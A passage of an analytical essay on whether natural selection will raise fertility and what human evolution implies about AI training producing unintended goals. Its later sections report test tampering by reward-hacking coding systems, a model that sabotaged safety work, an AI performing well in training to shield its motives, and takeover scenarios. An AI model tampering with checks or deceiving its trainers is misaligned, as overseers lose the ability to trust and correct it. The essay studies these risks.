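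The forecast depends on how much family sizes vary. For any distribution, the selection differential, θ − f, equals the variance divided by the mean. Collins and Page use a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so their differential is always one child. That adds 0.05 of a child every five years, enough to take Europe from about 1.6 to nearly 2.5 by 2100. But family sizes vary less where most couples stop at two. With the differential of 0.65 from the example above, Europe would reach only about 2.15.

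*Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a then-recent rise in fertility in rich countries was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement. Fertility has since fallen in most of those countries. The fall shows that other influences have been stronger than selection, but not that selection has stopped, because a recession or a shift to later motherhood could easily hide a gain of 0.01 of a child a year.

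French couples began limiting births about eight generations ago. At 0.2 of a child per generation, selection alone should have raised fertility by more than one and a half children by now. Fertility in France is higher than in most of Europe, which generous family policy may explain, but it is still below replacement.

### Why inheritance may be too weak or too slow

If heritability were 0.3 and conditions stayed the same, people should have roughly 0.3 more children for each extra sibling they have. The observed link seems to be weaker. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of the British upper classes in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' numbers of children ranged from 0.04 to 0.21, depending on which families the researchers included. If the correlation today were 0.1, and family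 sizes varied equally in both generations, people would have about 0.1 more children for each extra sibling. Multiplying 0.1 by the differential of 0.65 gives an increase of less than 0.07 children per generation. At that rate, fertility would take more than two hundred years to rise from 1.6 to 2.1.

Twin studies may give a higher figure because twins are the same age, so they face the same job market, house prices and ideas about family life, whereas a mother and daughter do not. The link between parents' and children's fertility is more relevant for predicting the next generation, and it includes the effects of upbringing as well as genes.

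Some results make the link between parents' and children's family size look stronger than it is. Collins and Page cite a Danish cohort born in 1968–69, in which the 8.8% of people with at least four siblings had 15.1% of the cohort's births by the end of 1994. But the cohort's members were only about 26 years old then, so some of the difference probably arose because people from large families had children earlier. The trend over time is also unclear. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for the generation of the late 1920s. Most earlier research elsewhere had found it steady or growing.

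Culture can also change faster than selection can respond. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled people who acquire ways of life from others as well as from their parents. Colleran describes two versions of the model. In the first, a way of life that involves few children appears, the 80% of people who prefer it adopt it, and births fall. The minority who prefer large families then have more children, pass on the preference and eventually become the majority. In the second, people have several preferences and new ways of life keep appearing. Someone who isn't drawn to a demanding career may still choose the next alternative to having children, so low fertility can last.

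Collins and Page accept that new ways of life could delay a recovery, such as virtual reality so absorbing that people spend less time with one another. But they think the biggest shocks may be over. Contraception is already reliable and nearly all children survive, so any further fall in births would have to come from a kind of pressure that today's larger families haven't already resisted. That is plausible, but a new habit can spread in ten years, while selection takes about thirty years to respond even once.

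Weaker selection might also be lowering fertility. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026) argues that selection no longer removes harmful mutations as effectively, and that this is already reducing people's biological ability to have children. Couples who could have had ten children now often have two, the same number as couples who conceive with difficulty. The mechanism is plausible, but new mutations build up slowly, so a noticeable effect after only a few generations would be surprising.

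### The Amish and the Haredim

Some communities already have very high fertility, and they may matter more than any gene. A group that averages F children per woman grows, without converts, only if

r × F / 2 > 1

where r is the share of its children who stay and keep its customs. A church whose members average 2.4 children must keep more than 83% of them. If it keeps 80%, it shrinks, even though its members have more than enough children to replace themselves and most of the children follow their parents.

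The Amish have a much larger margin. With about six children per woman, they need to keep only a third of their children in the community to maintain their numbers, and they keep roughly 85–90%. Their population in North America grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024. The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, average about 6.4 children per woman in Israel, and perhaps one in seven people raised in the community leaves it.

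Such growth is a form of cultural selection, in which customs become more common because the people who hold them multiply or attract others. It doesn't require genetic differences, since a baby adopted by an Amish family would probably grow up to have a large family too. Amish children leave school at about 14 and have little contact with outside media. Both customs encourage early marriage and make leaving harder, so they raise both F and r. Genetic selection may also occur if people who dislike that life tend to leave and take their genes with them.

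The forum post *Demography and Destiny* argues that groups like these will gradually replace everyone else. The Amish double about every twenty years, and at that rate they would outnumber today's American population in about two centuries. But a community of hundreds of millions couldn't live as the Amish do now, on cheap farmland and trade with a much larger outside world. Fertility can also fall within these groups. The Hutterites once averaged more than ten children and now have about half as many or fewer, and the Haredi average in Israel has fallen from about 7.5 in the early 2000s.

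### What a recovery would show

If fertility in rich countries does climb to 2.5 by 2100, that would weaken the case for the behaviour claim, because people would be leaving more descendants than their grandparents did. It wouldn't refute the claim, since 2.5 is still far below the six children that Amish couples have on ordinary incomes.

A rise in fertility caused by selection would have much less bearing on the goal claim. Selection can raise births by making people fonder of babies, more devout, quicker to conceive or worse at planning, and some of the genetic variants now spreading are associated with less schooling. None of these changes requires anyone to want more descendants. A woman who loves looking after infants may have five children, but donating eggs to a stranger would give her nothing she cares about. An Amish father of eight probably believes that children are a blessing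 from God, and would almost certainly refuse to donate sperm.

Selection could in principle favour a desire for descendants as such. If the average man has two children, a sperm donor with 100 has a relative fitness of 50. If his sons inherited whatever drove him to donate, the tendency would spread very fast until willing donors outnumbered recipients. But large-scale sperm donation has existed for only two or three generations, and there may be no such heritable tendency for selection to act on.

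## What the fertility cases show about artificial intelligence

A couple who stopped at two children could understand what natural selection favoured in their ancestors and still not want a third. Some writers on AI risk fear that an AI system could similarly understand what its developers rewarded in training and still have different goals.

Developers make a modern AI system by training a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little so that the network scores better on some measure. Developers don't write the system's motives line by line, and they usually don't know quite why the trained network scores well.

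### The argument from human evolution

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue published in 2023, quotes a 2022 version of the argument by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Soares wrote that apes ate because they were hungry and mated because sex felt good, since they couldn't reason about fitness. Their human descendants could, but in his account they didn't begin to eat and mate for the sake of fitness. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

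Yudkowsky and Soares used the comparison again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, along with the example of artificial sweeteners. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

The part of the argument that depends on human evolution has five steps.

1. Natural selection favoured genes that led their carriers to reproduce.
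2. It produced creatures intelligent enough to understand this and act on it.
3. Those creatures do not have fitness as a goal, and pursue proxy motives such as sex, status and the care of children.
4. AI training resembles natural selection, because it keeps whatever performs well, whatever motives lie behind the performance.
5. An AI system may therefore fail to adopt what its training rewards as its goal, and this may show only when the system becomes more capable or its circumstances change.

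The shortage of sperm donors is good evidence that people do not have fitness as a goal. But birth records provide no evidence about whether AI training resembles natural selection, because that is a question about computers.

### What can happen and what will probably happen

If selection for reproduction produced minds that don't aim at reproduction, that one clear case is enough to show that selecting for a result doesn't guarantee a mind that wants it. Hardly any critics dispute this.

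Showing that it will probably happen with AI takes much more evidence. One house fire proves that wiring can start fires, but predicting whether a particular house will burn requires inspecting its wiring. Having eight billion people to study adds little, because they share nearly all their evolved motives and so are closer to one case than to eight billion.

Soares has asked people to distinguish several claims. One is that humans don't literally maximize their fitness and often trade it off against other things. A second is that if an AI valued goodness only the way people value fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good. A third is that AI systems won't leave humanity a decent share of the universe out of niceness. Soares hopes the first claim is uncontroversial and accepts that the second is more open to argument.

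Partial concern is worrying because two similar aims can lead to very different choices once there are enough options. A forager who wanted sex and healthy children had few ways to get them without having babies, while a couple in Stockholm have many, some of which leave almost no descendants.

Parental love complicates this. Soares correctly points out that people can love their children without being fitness maximizers. But writers who mention only condoms leave out that selection also produced this love, which is one of the most dependable kinds of care and has survived the move from the savanna to the city. If AI treats human welfare the way people treat fitness, we should worry, because a man who adores his two children still doesn't donate sperm, even though that would spread his genes. If AI treats us the way parents treat their children, the prospects are much better. The fertility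 evidence doesn't settle which comparison is right.

### Did selection ever have one target?

Some critics deny that selection ever had reproduction as its target. On their view, selection favours particular traits, such as wing colour in moths, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. Birds in soot-blackened English towns caught pale peppered moths more easily, so dark moths became common, and the pale ones returned when the air cleared. Similarly, if a hobbyist bred moths for paleness, each copy of a gene variant for pale wings might leave 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the dark variant 32.5. Those numbers are the variants' fitness, but the hobbyist's target would be pale wings.

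If these critics are right, people haven't abandoned anything they evolved to pursue. Selection favoured a liking for sex, affection for children and much else, and people still have all of it. They have also long weighed children against other things. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, the anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Women often had babies from brief affairs before settling with a husband, and many buried those babies at birth.

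The hobbyist, however, chose paleness, and the pale moths' higher fitness followed from that choice, whereas wild dark moths spread in the towns because more of them lived to breed. The traits favoured in the wild change, but each is favoured because it helps the moths reproduce. Similarly, training a Go program may reward one tactic early on and a different one later, but always because the tactic wins games.

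The infanticide figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. A mother who can carry only one small child through the forest may raise more children to adulthood if she abandons a newborn, just as a bird can raise more young from a smaller brood. This explanation doesn't apply to healthy men who don't donate to sperm banks.

The critics are right that contraception didn't suddenly change people's motives, even though the results changed. That is little comfort to an AI developer because, according to the argument, an AI system would also keep its original motives but produce very different results in a new setting.

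### How training differs from selection

Natural selection changes how common gene variants are. If a variant makes up a share p of the gene pool, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p × w / w̄

where w is the average number of copies that each copy of the variant leaves, and w̄ is the average for all variants. The usual method of training a network, gradient descent, changes each weight θ to

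θ′ = θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

where L, the loss, measures how badly the network is doing, ∂L/∂θ is how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose slightly, and η sets the size of the step.

Neither formula contains a term for motives. A weight or gene variant that produces good results for the wrong reasons does just as well as one that produces them for the right reasons. This is the best reason to compare the two processes, and I don't think any of the differences below removes it.

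| | Natural selection | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning | The weights of the network that people will use |
| How often | Once a generation | Every few seconds, sometimes faster |
| Can the target be represented? | Not by our ancestors, who had no concept of fitness | Often, since language models learn what people mean by honesty or kindness |
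| Can a designer intervene? | There is no designer | Developers can change the examples, the rewards and the tests |

Our species has existed for roughly 12,000 generations. A training run that updates the weights every ten seconds makes about 780,000 updates in three months, and each one adjusts the network directly.

The thing being changed matters even more than how often it changes. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm chooses moves based on the pixels, while an outer algorithm edits the inner one to improve its play. In human evolution, the brain is the inner algorithm and natural selection is the outer one. But a brain also learns on its own, and most of what it learns is lost when the person dies.

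*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes an analogy between human evolution and AI development. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. Even if culture passes on only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates knowledge roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution does. Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because culture let them pass on learning that had previously been lost. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so he sees no reason to expect the same leap from AI.

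Pope makes a related point about goals. A woman in Seoul who wants one child learned what to want while growing up there, rather than learning it as a forager on the savanna and then moving to a city. Foragers and modern people are products of separate training runs, so comparing them doesn't show how a mind behaves when its surroundings change after training.

The evidence that people copy family sizes from those around them supports Pope here, but it doesn't explain every case. When Romania ended its ban on abortion, births dropped almost at once. The adults who stopped having babies had formed their wishes years before, and only their options had changed. Their case is much closer to that of a mind whose goals are already formed when its surroundings change, and it resulted in far fewer descendants.

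Pope's critics reply that fine control during training is irrelevant if the system later meets conditions that training never covered. According to a rejoinder that appears with *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, evolution and AI development share some causes, but these play different roles in the two processes. One could therefore consistently expect trouble from evolution and none from AI. That is true, but it only removes a reason to expect trouble from AI.

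### Understanding the target and wanting it

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that AI systems are better placed to adopt human values than our ancestors were to adopt reproductive fitness as a goal, because the systems encounter human values directly in training. Researchers can also penalize a system for unwanted behavior, whereas natural selection couldn't penalize a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed.

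Understanding a goal isn't enough to make someone pursue it, as our couple show, but when the understanding comes also matters. People learned about fitness only after selection had shaped their motives. A language model learns what honesty is partway through its training, and later training can connect that concept to what the model does. People's indifference to fitness is therefore very weak evidence about the effects of that later training.

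An AI's early understanding of its training could also make things worse. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, agrees with Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that training an AI to maximize a reward doesn't generally produce one that wants the reward. Christiano adds that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any motive might score well in training, because scoring well would preserve its influence over the world. Foragers didn't have children to stop natural selection from changing human nature, but an AI that understood its training might perform well to stop training from changing its motives. Its good behaviour would then be poor evidence of what those motives were.

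### Does a large population count as success?

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion, that human evolution is an example of successful alignment. Measured by population, humans are more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical great ape species. There are about 8.2 billion of us and at most about 300,000 chimpanzees. Cannell argues that if intelligence tended to make a species neglect reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of clever species that had died out, and we don't. Some people also deliberately pursue descendants, and Cannell mentions the old nobility's concern with bloodlines.

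A reply published with *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* is that selection doesn't favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and the two can conflict. Suppose couples have two children each where nobody carries a certain gene variant. Carriers always have 0.1 more children than other people, but the variant harms everyone, so each ten-point rise in its share costs every couple 0.05 of a child. The variant spreads until everybody has it, and couples then average

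2.0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.6

At every stage, selection favoured the variant that has taken the population below replacement. Human numbers also grew mainly because fewer children died, not because people began to want more descendants.

Cannell regards the exact definition of fitness as a quibble, since humans are doing well on any reasonable measure. For Cannell, the question that matters for AI is whether imperfect motives lead to disaster, and for our species they haven't. This argument is better than the population figures used to support it. Someone who fears extinction from AI needs only a machine that leaves us alive and reasonably free, even if it doesn't maximize human welfare. But humans are again a single case, and a species that had died out wouldn't be around to discuss it, as Cannell acknowledges.

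In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell also concedes that the comparison with a whole species breaks down if one AI suddenly takes over the world, which would be like a single medieval person gaining control of everything by magic. Cannell gives the resulting world a 50% to 90% chance of still doing reasonably well by the standard of fitness, and calls that a high risk of doom. Cannell instead expects many AIs to share power, with their differences averaging out.

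Averaging works less well the more alike the AIs are. Suppose each AI has a small concern for people, of size 0.1, plus unrelated wishes with a standard deviation of 1. If those wishes are independent between AIs, their average over N AIs has a standard deviation of 1/√N. With 10,000 AIs that is 0.01, a tenth of the concern for people. But if the wishes have a correlation of 0.25 between any two AIs, the standard deviation of their average never falls below √0.25, or 0.5, however many AIs there are, so the concern for people is at most a fifth as large.

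Couples differ in many ways, yet whole countries moved towards two children within a few decades because people were responding to the same wages, schools and admired examples. AIs from a handful of companies, trained on much the same text, would presumably have a lot in common, which is a reason to worry that their behaviour could also shift in the same direction.

### Can developers test for new conditions?

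The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the comparison with evolution misses the main difference. Developers are trying to make systems that will pursue the intended goals in new situations, whereas evolution had no aim of making creatures that would pursue fitness in new surroundings. Developers can watch a system in a wide range of situations, including some designed to make it fail, and correct the problems they see. They can also inspect the network to a limited extent and train against a general desire for power, which selection often favoured.

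If somebody had put sperm banks all over the savanna for a thousand generations, men with an urge to donate to them would have left far more descendants, and the urge would probably be common today. Nobody was there to plan this, but a developer who worries about what an AI system will do with the password to a company's bank account can include a fake bank account in its training.

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares answer that MacAskill attacks only the first step of the book's case. They read the comparison with evolution as showing that the link between training and motives is complicated and hard to predict. The rest of the case relies on the claims that some unwanted motives are hard to detect or remove, and that others may appear only after a system has reflected for a long time, changed itself or built its own successors.

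This seems a fair account of the logic, although some critics doubt that many readers of the book would separate the steps so carefully. It also gives human evolution a smaller role in the argument. If the comparison supports only the claim that motives are hard to predict, then small families are no evidence about how hard it is to find or correct a bad motive, and people who cite them as evidence that AI will kill everyone leave out most of the argument.

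Testing helps most with situations that testers can stage. If an unwanted motive affects a system's behavior once in every million ordinary situations, three million independent tests have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. If it affects behavior only when the system could really seize control of a country, ordinary tests won't reveal it, and a very capable system might recognize a staged opportunity as fake. Christiano is more hopeful, because developers can keep training systems as their intelligence gradually rises, without relying on one huge jump from weak systems to strong ones. That reason for hope no longer applies if such a jump does happen, or if a company stops checking because its product sells well.

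### Breeding as a closer comparison

Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for training and prefers animal breeding, because breeders select for the traits they want. He thinks that if people had been bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would quite likely be both, at least across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully, it might fail only once people's abilities were far beyond ours.

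Others have since developed the comparison with dogs. Breeders turned a dangerous predator into an animal that mostly likes people, and the breeds that attack strangers are mainly those they bred for aggression. Training an AI should be able to do better, since gradient descent adjusts behaviour directly while a breeder must wait for a useful mutation. Even so, a superintelligent dog might not be safe. It could decide it would be happier with a perfect owner of its own design than with its current one.

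Breeding also changes traits that the breeder wasn't watching. Pugs have the faces people wanted, and they also have trouble breathing. Breeders selected laying hens for the number of eggs they produced, and a good modern hen lays around 300 a year, many times more than her wild relatives. But hens stop laying when they become broody, so this selection also left most of them with little urge to sit on eggs and hatch them.

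Unmeasured traits are a problem in training too, because many different rules can fit the same training data. Ten yes-or-no features can combine into 1,024 situations. If a rule must answer yes or no in each situation and training covers 1,000 of them, then 2²⁴ rules, or almost 17 million, give the same answers in training but differ in the other 24 situations.

The danger is smaller than that number suggests, because networks tend to learn simple rules and most of the 17 million are very complicated. But the simplest rule can still be the wrong one. For the household robot whose training boxes were all red, "put toys in something red" was at least as simple as "put toys in a box". To prevent the mistake, the developer would have had to realize in advance that colour might matter.

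### Evidence from the models themselves

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that people should drop the analogy between evolution and AI training. The analogy may have been reasonable in 2005, when nobody had systems like today's to study. Now researchers can examine how trained models behave outside their training, and even poor evidence of that kind is more useful than a broad comparison with evolution. The essay also points out that selection works on genomes, and a genome can hardly specify an abstract goal that every adult will have whatever their upbringing. Selection's failure to instill such a goal is therefore weak evidence that training will fail to shape a network.

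*The Evolution Argument Sucks* is less convincing about fertility. It equates passing on some of one's traits with propagating one's genes, and concludes that humans are somewhat aligned with that task. Most people like the idea of a future with people in it, and many want a child who takes after them, but someone can want both and be satisfied with one child, or with other people's children.

Defenders reply that the argument doesn't depend on evolution. They say that a good training score isn't enough to tell us what produced it, and that human history is just one illustration of this. One reply in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists other things the analogy seems to get right. For instance, people who attack AI systems with specially designed inputs can usually beat the defences, and arms races are also common in evolution. However, such matches are easy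 to find afterwards, and they are stronger evidence if someone predicted them beforehand.

Experiments on trained systems support the basic worry. In one, researchers trained an AI to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still jump over obstacles well, so its skill had carried over to the new levels, but it apparently hadn't been aiming for the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer, which is the kind of correction MacAskill has in mind.

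Other systems pursue the reward itself, by routes their developers never intended. For example, a coding system rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Such a system resembles the rare man who donates to every sperm bank that will have him. Most men ignore this easy way to father more children, so fertility is a poor guide to this sort of cheating, which can do harm precisely because the system pursues what training rewarded.

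Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse in other settings, and sometimes sabotaged work on AI safety. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable there, the model still cheated, but most of the wider bad behaviour did not appear. Since the same rewarded act led to different results depending on how the developers had presented it, this is good evidence that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. It is also evidence that developers, unlike natural selection, can influence the outcome with fairly simple means.

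Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a later test, reported by Anthropic, of whether models care about the consequences of their answers. Models grading transcripts gave positive judgments about 74% of the time when told that a negative judgment would lead to the author's punishment, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive judgment would. The reviewer mainly objects that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things, but admits that this result suggests it might be starting to happen.

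A grader that aimed only at accuracy would have given the same judgments both times. The models seem to have prioritized sparing the author over the task, though they may have reacted to the word "punished" without having anything we would call a wish. It is also unclear whether training failed here, because developers reward models for kindness as well as accuracy. A better experiment would reward a model only for accurate grading and first mention punishment after training.
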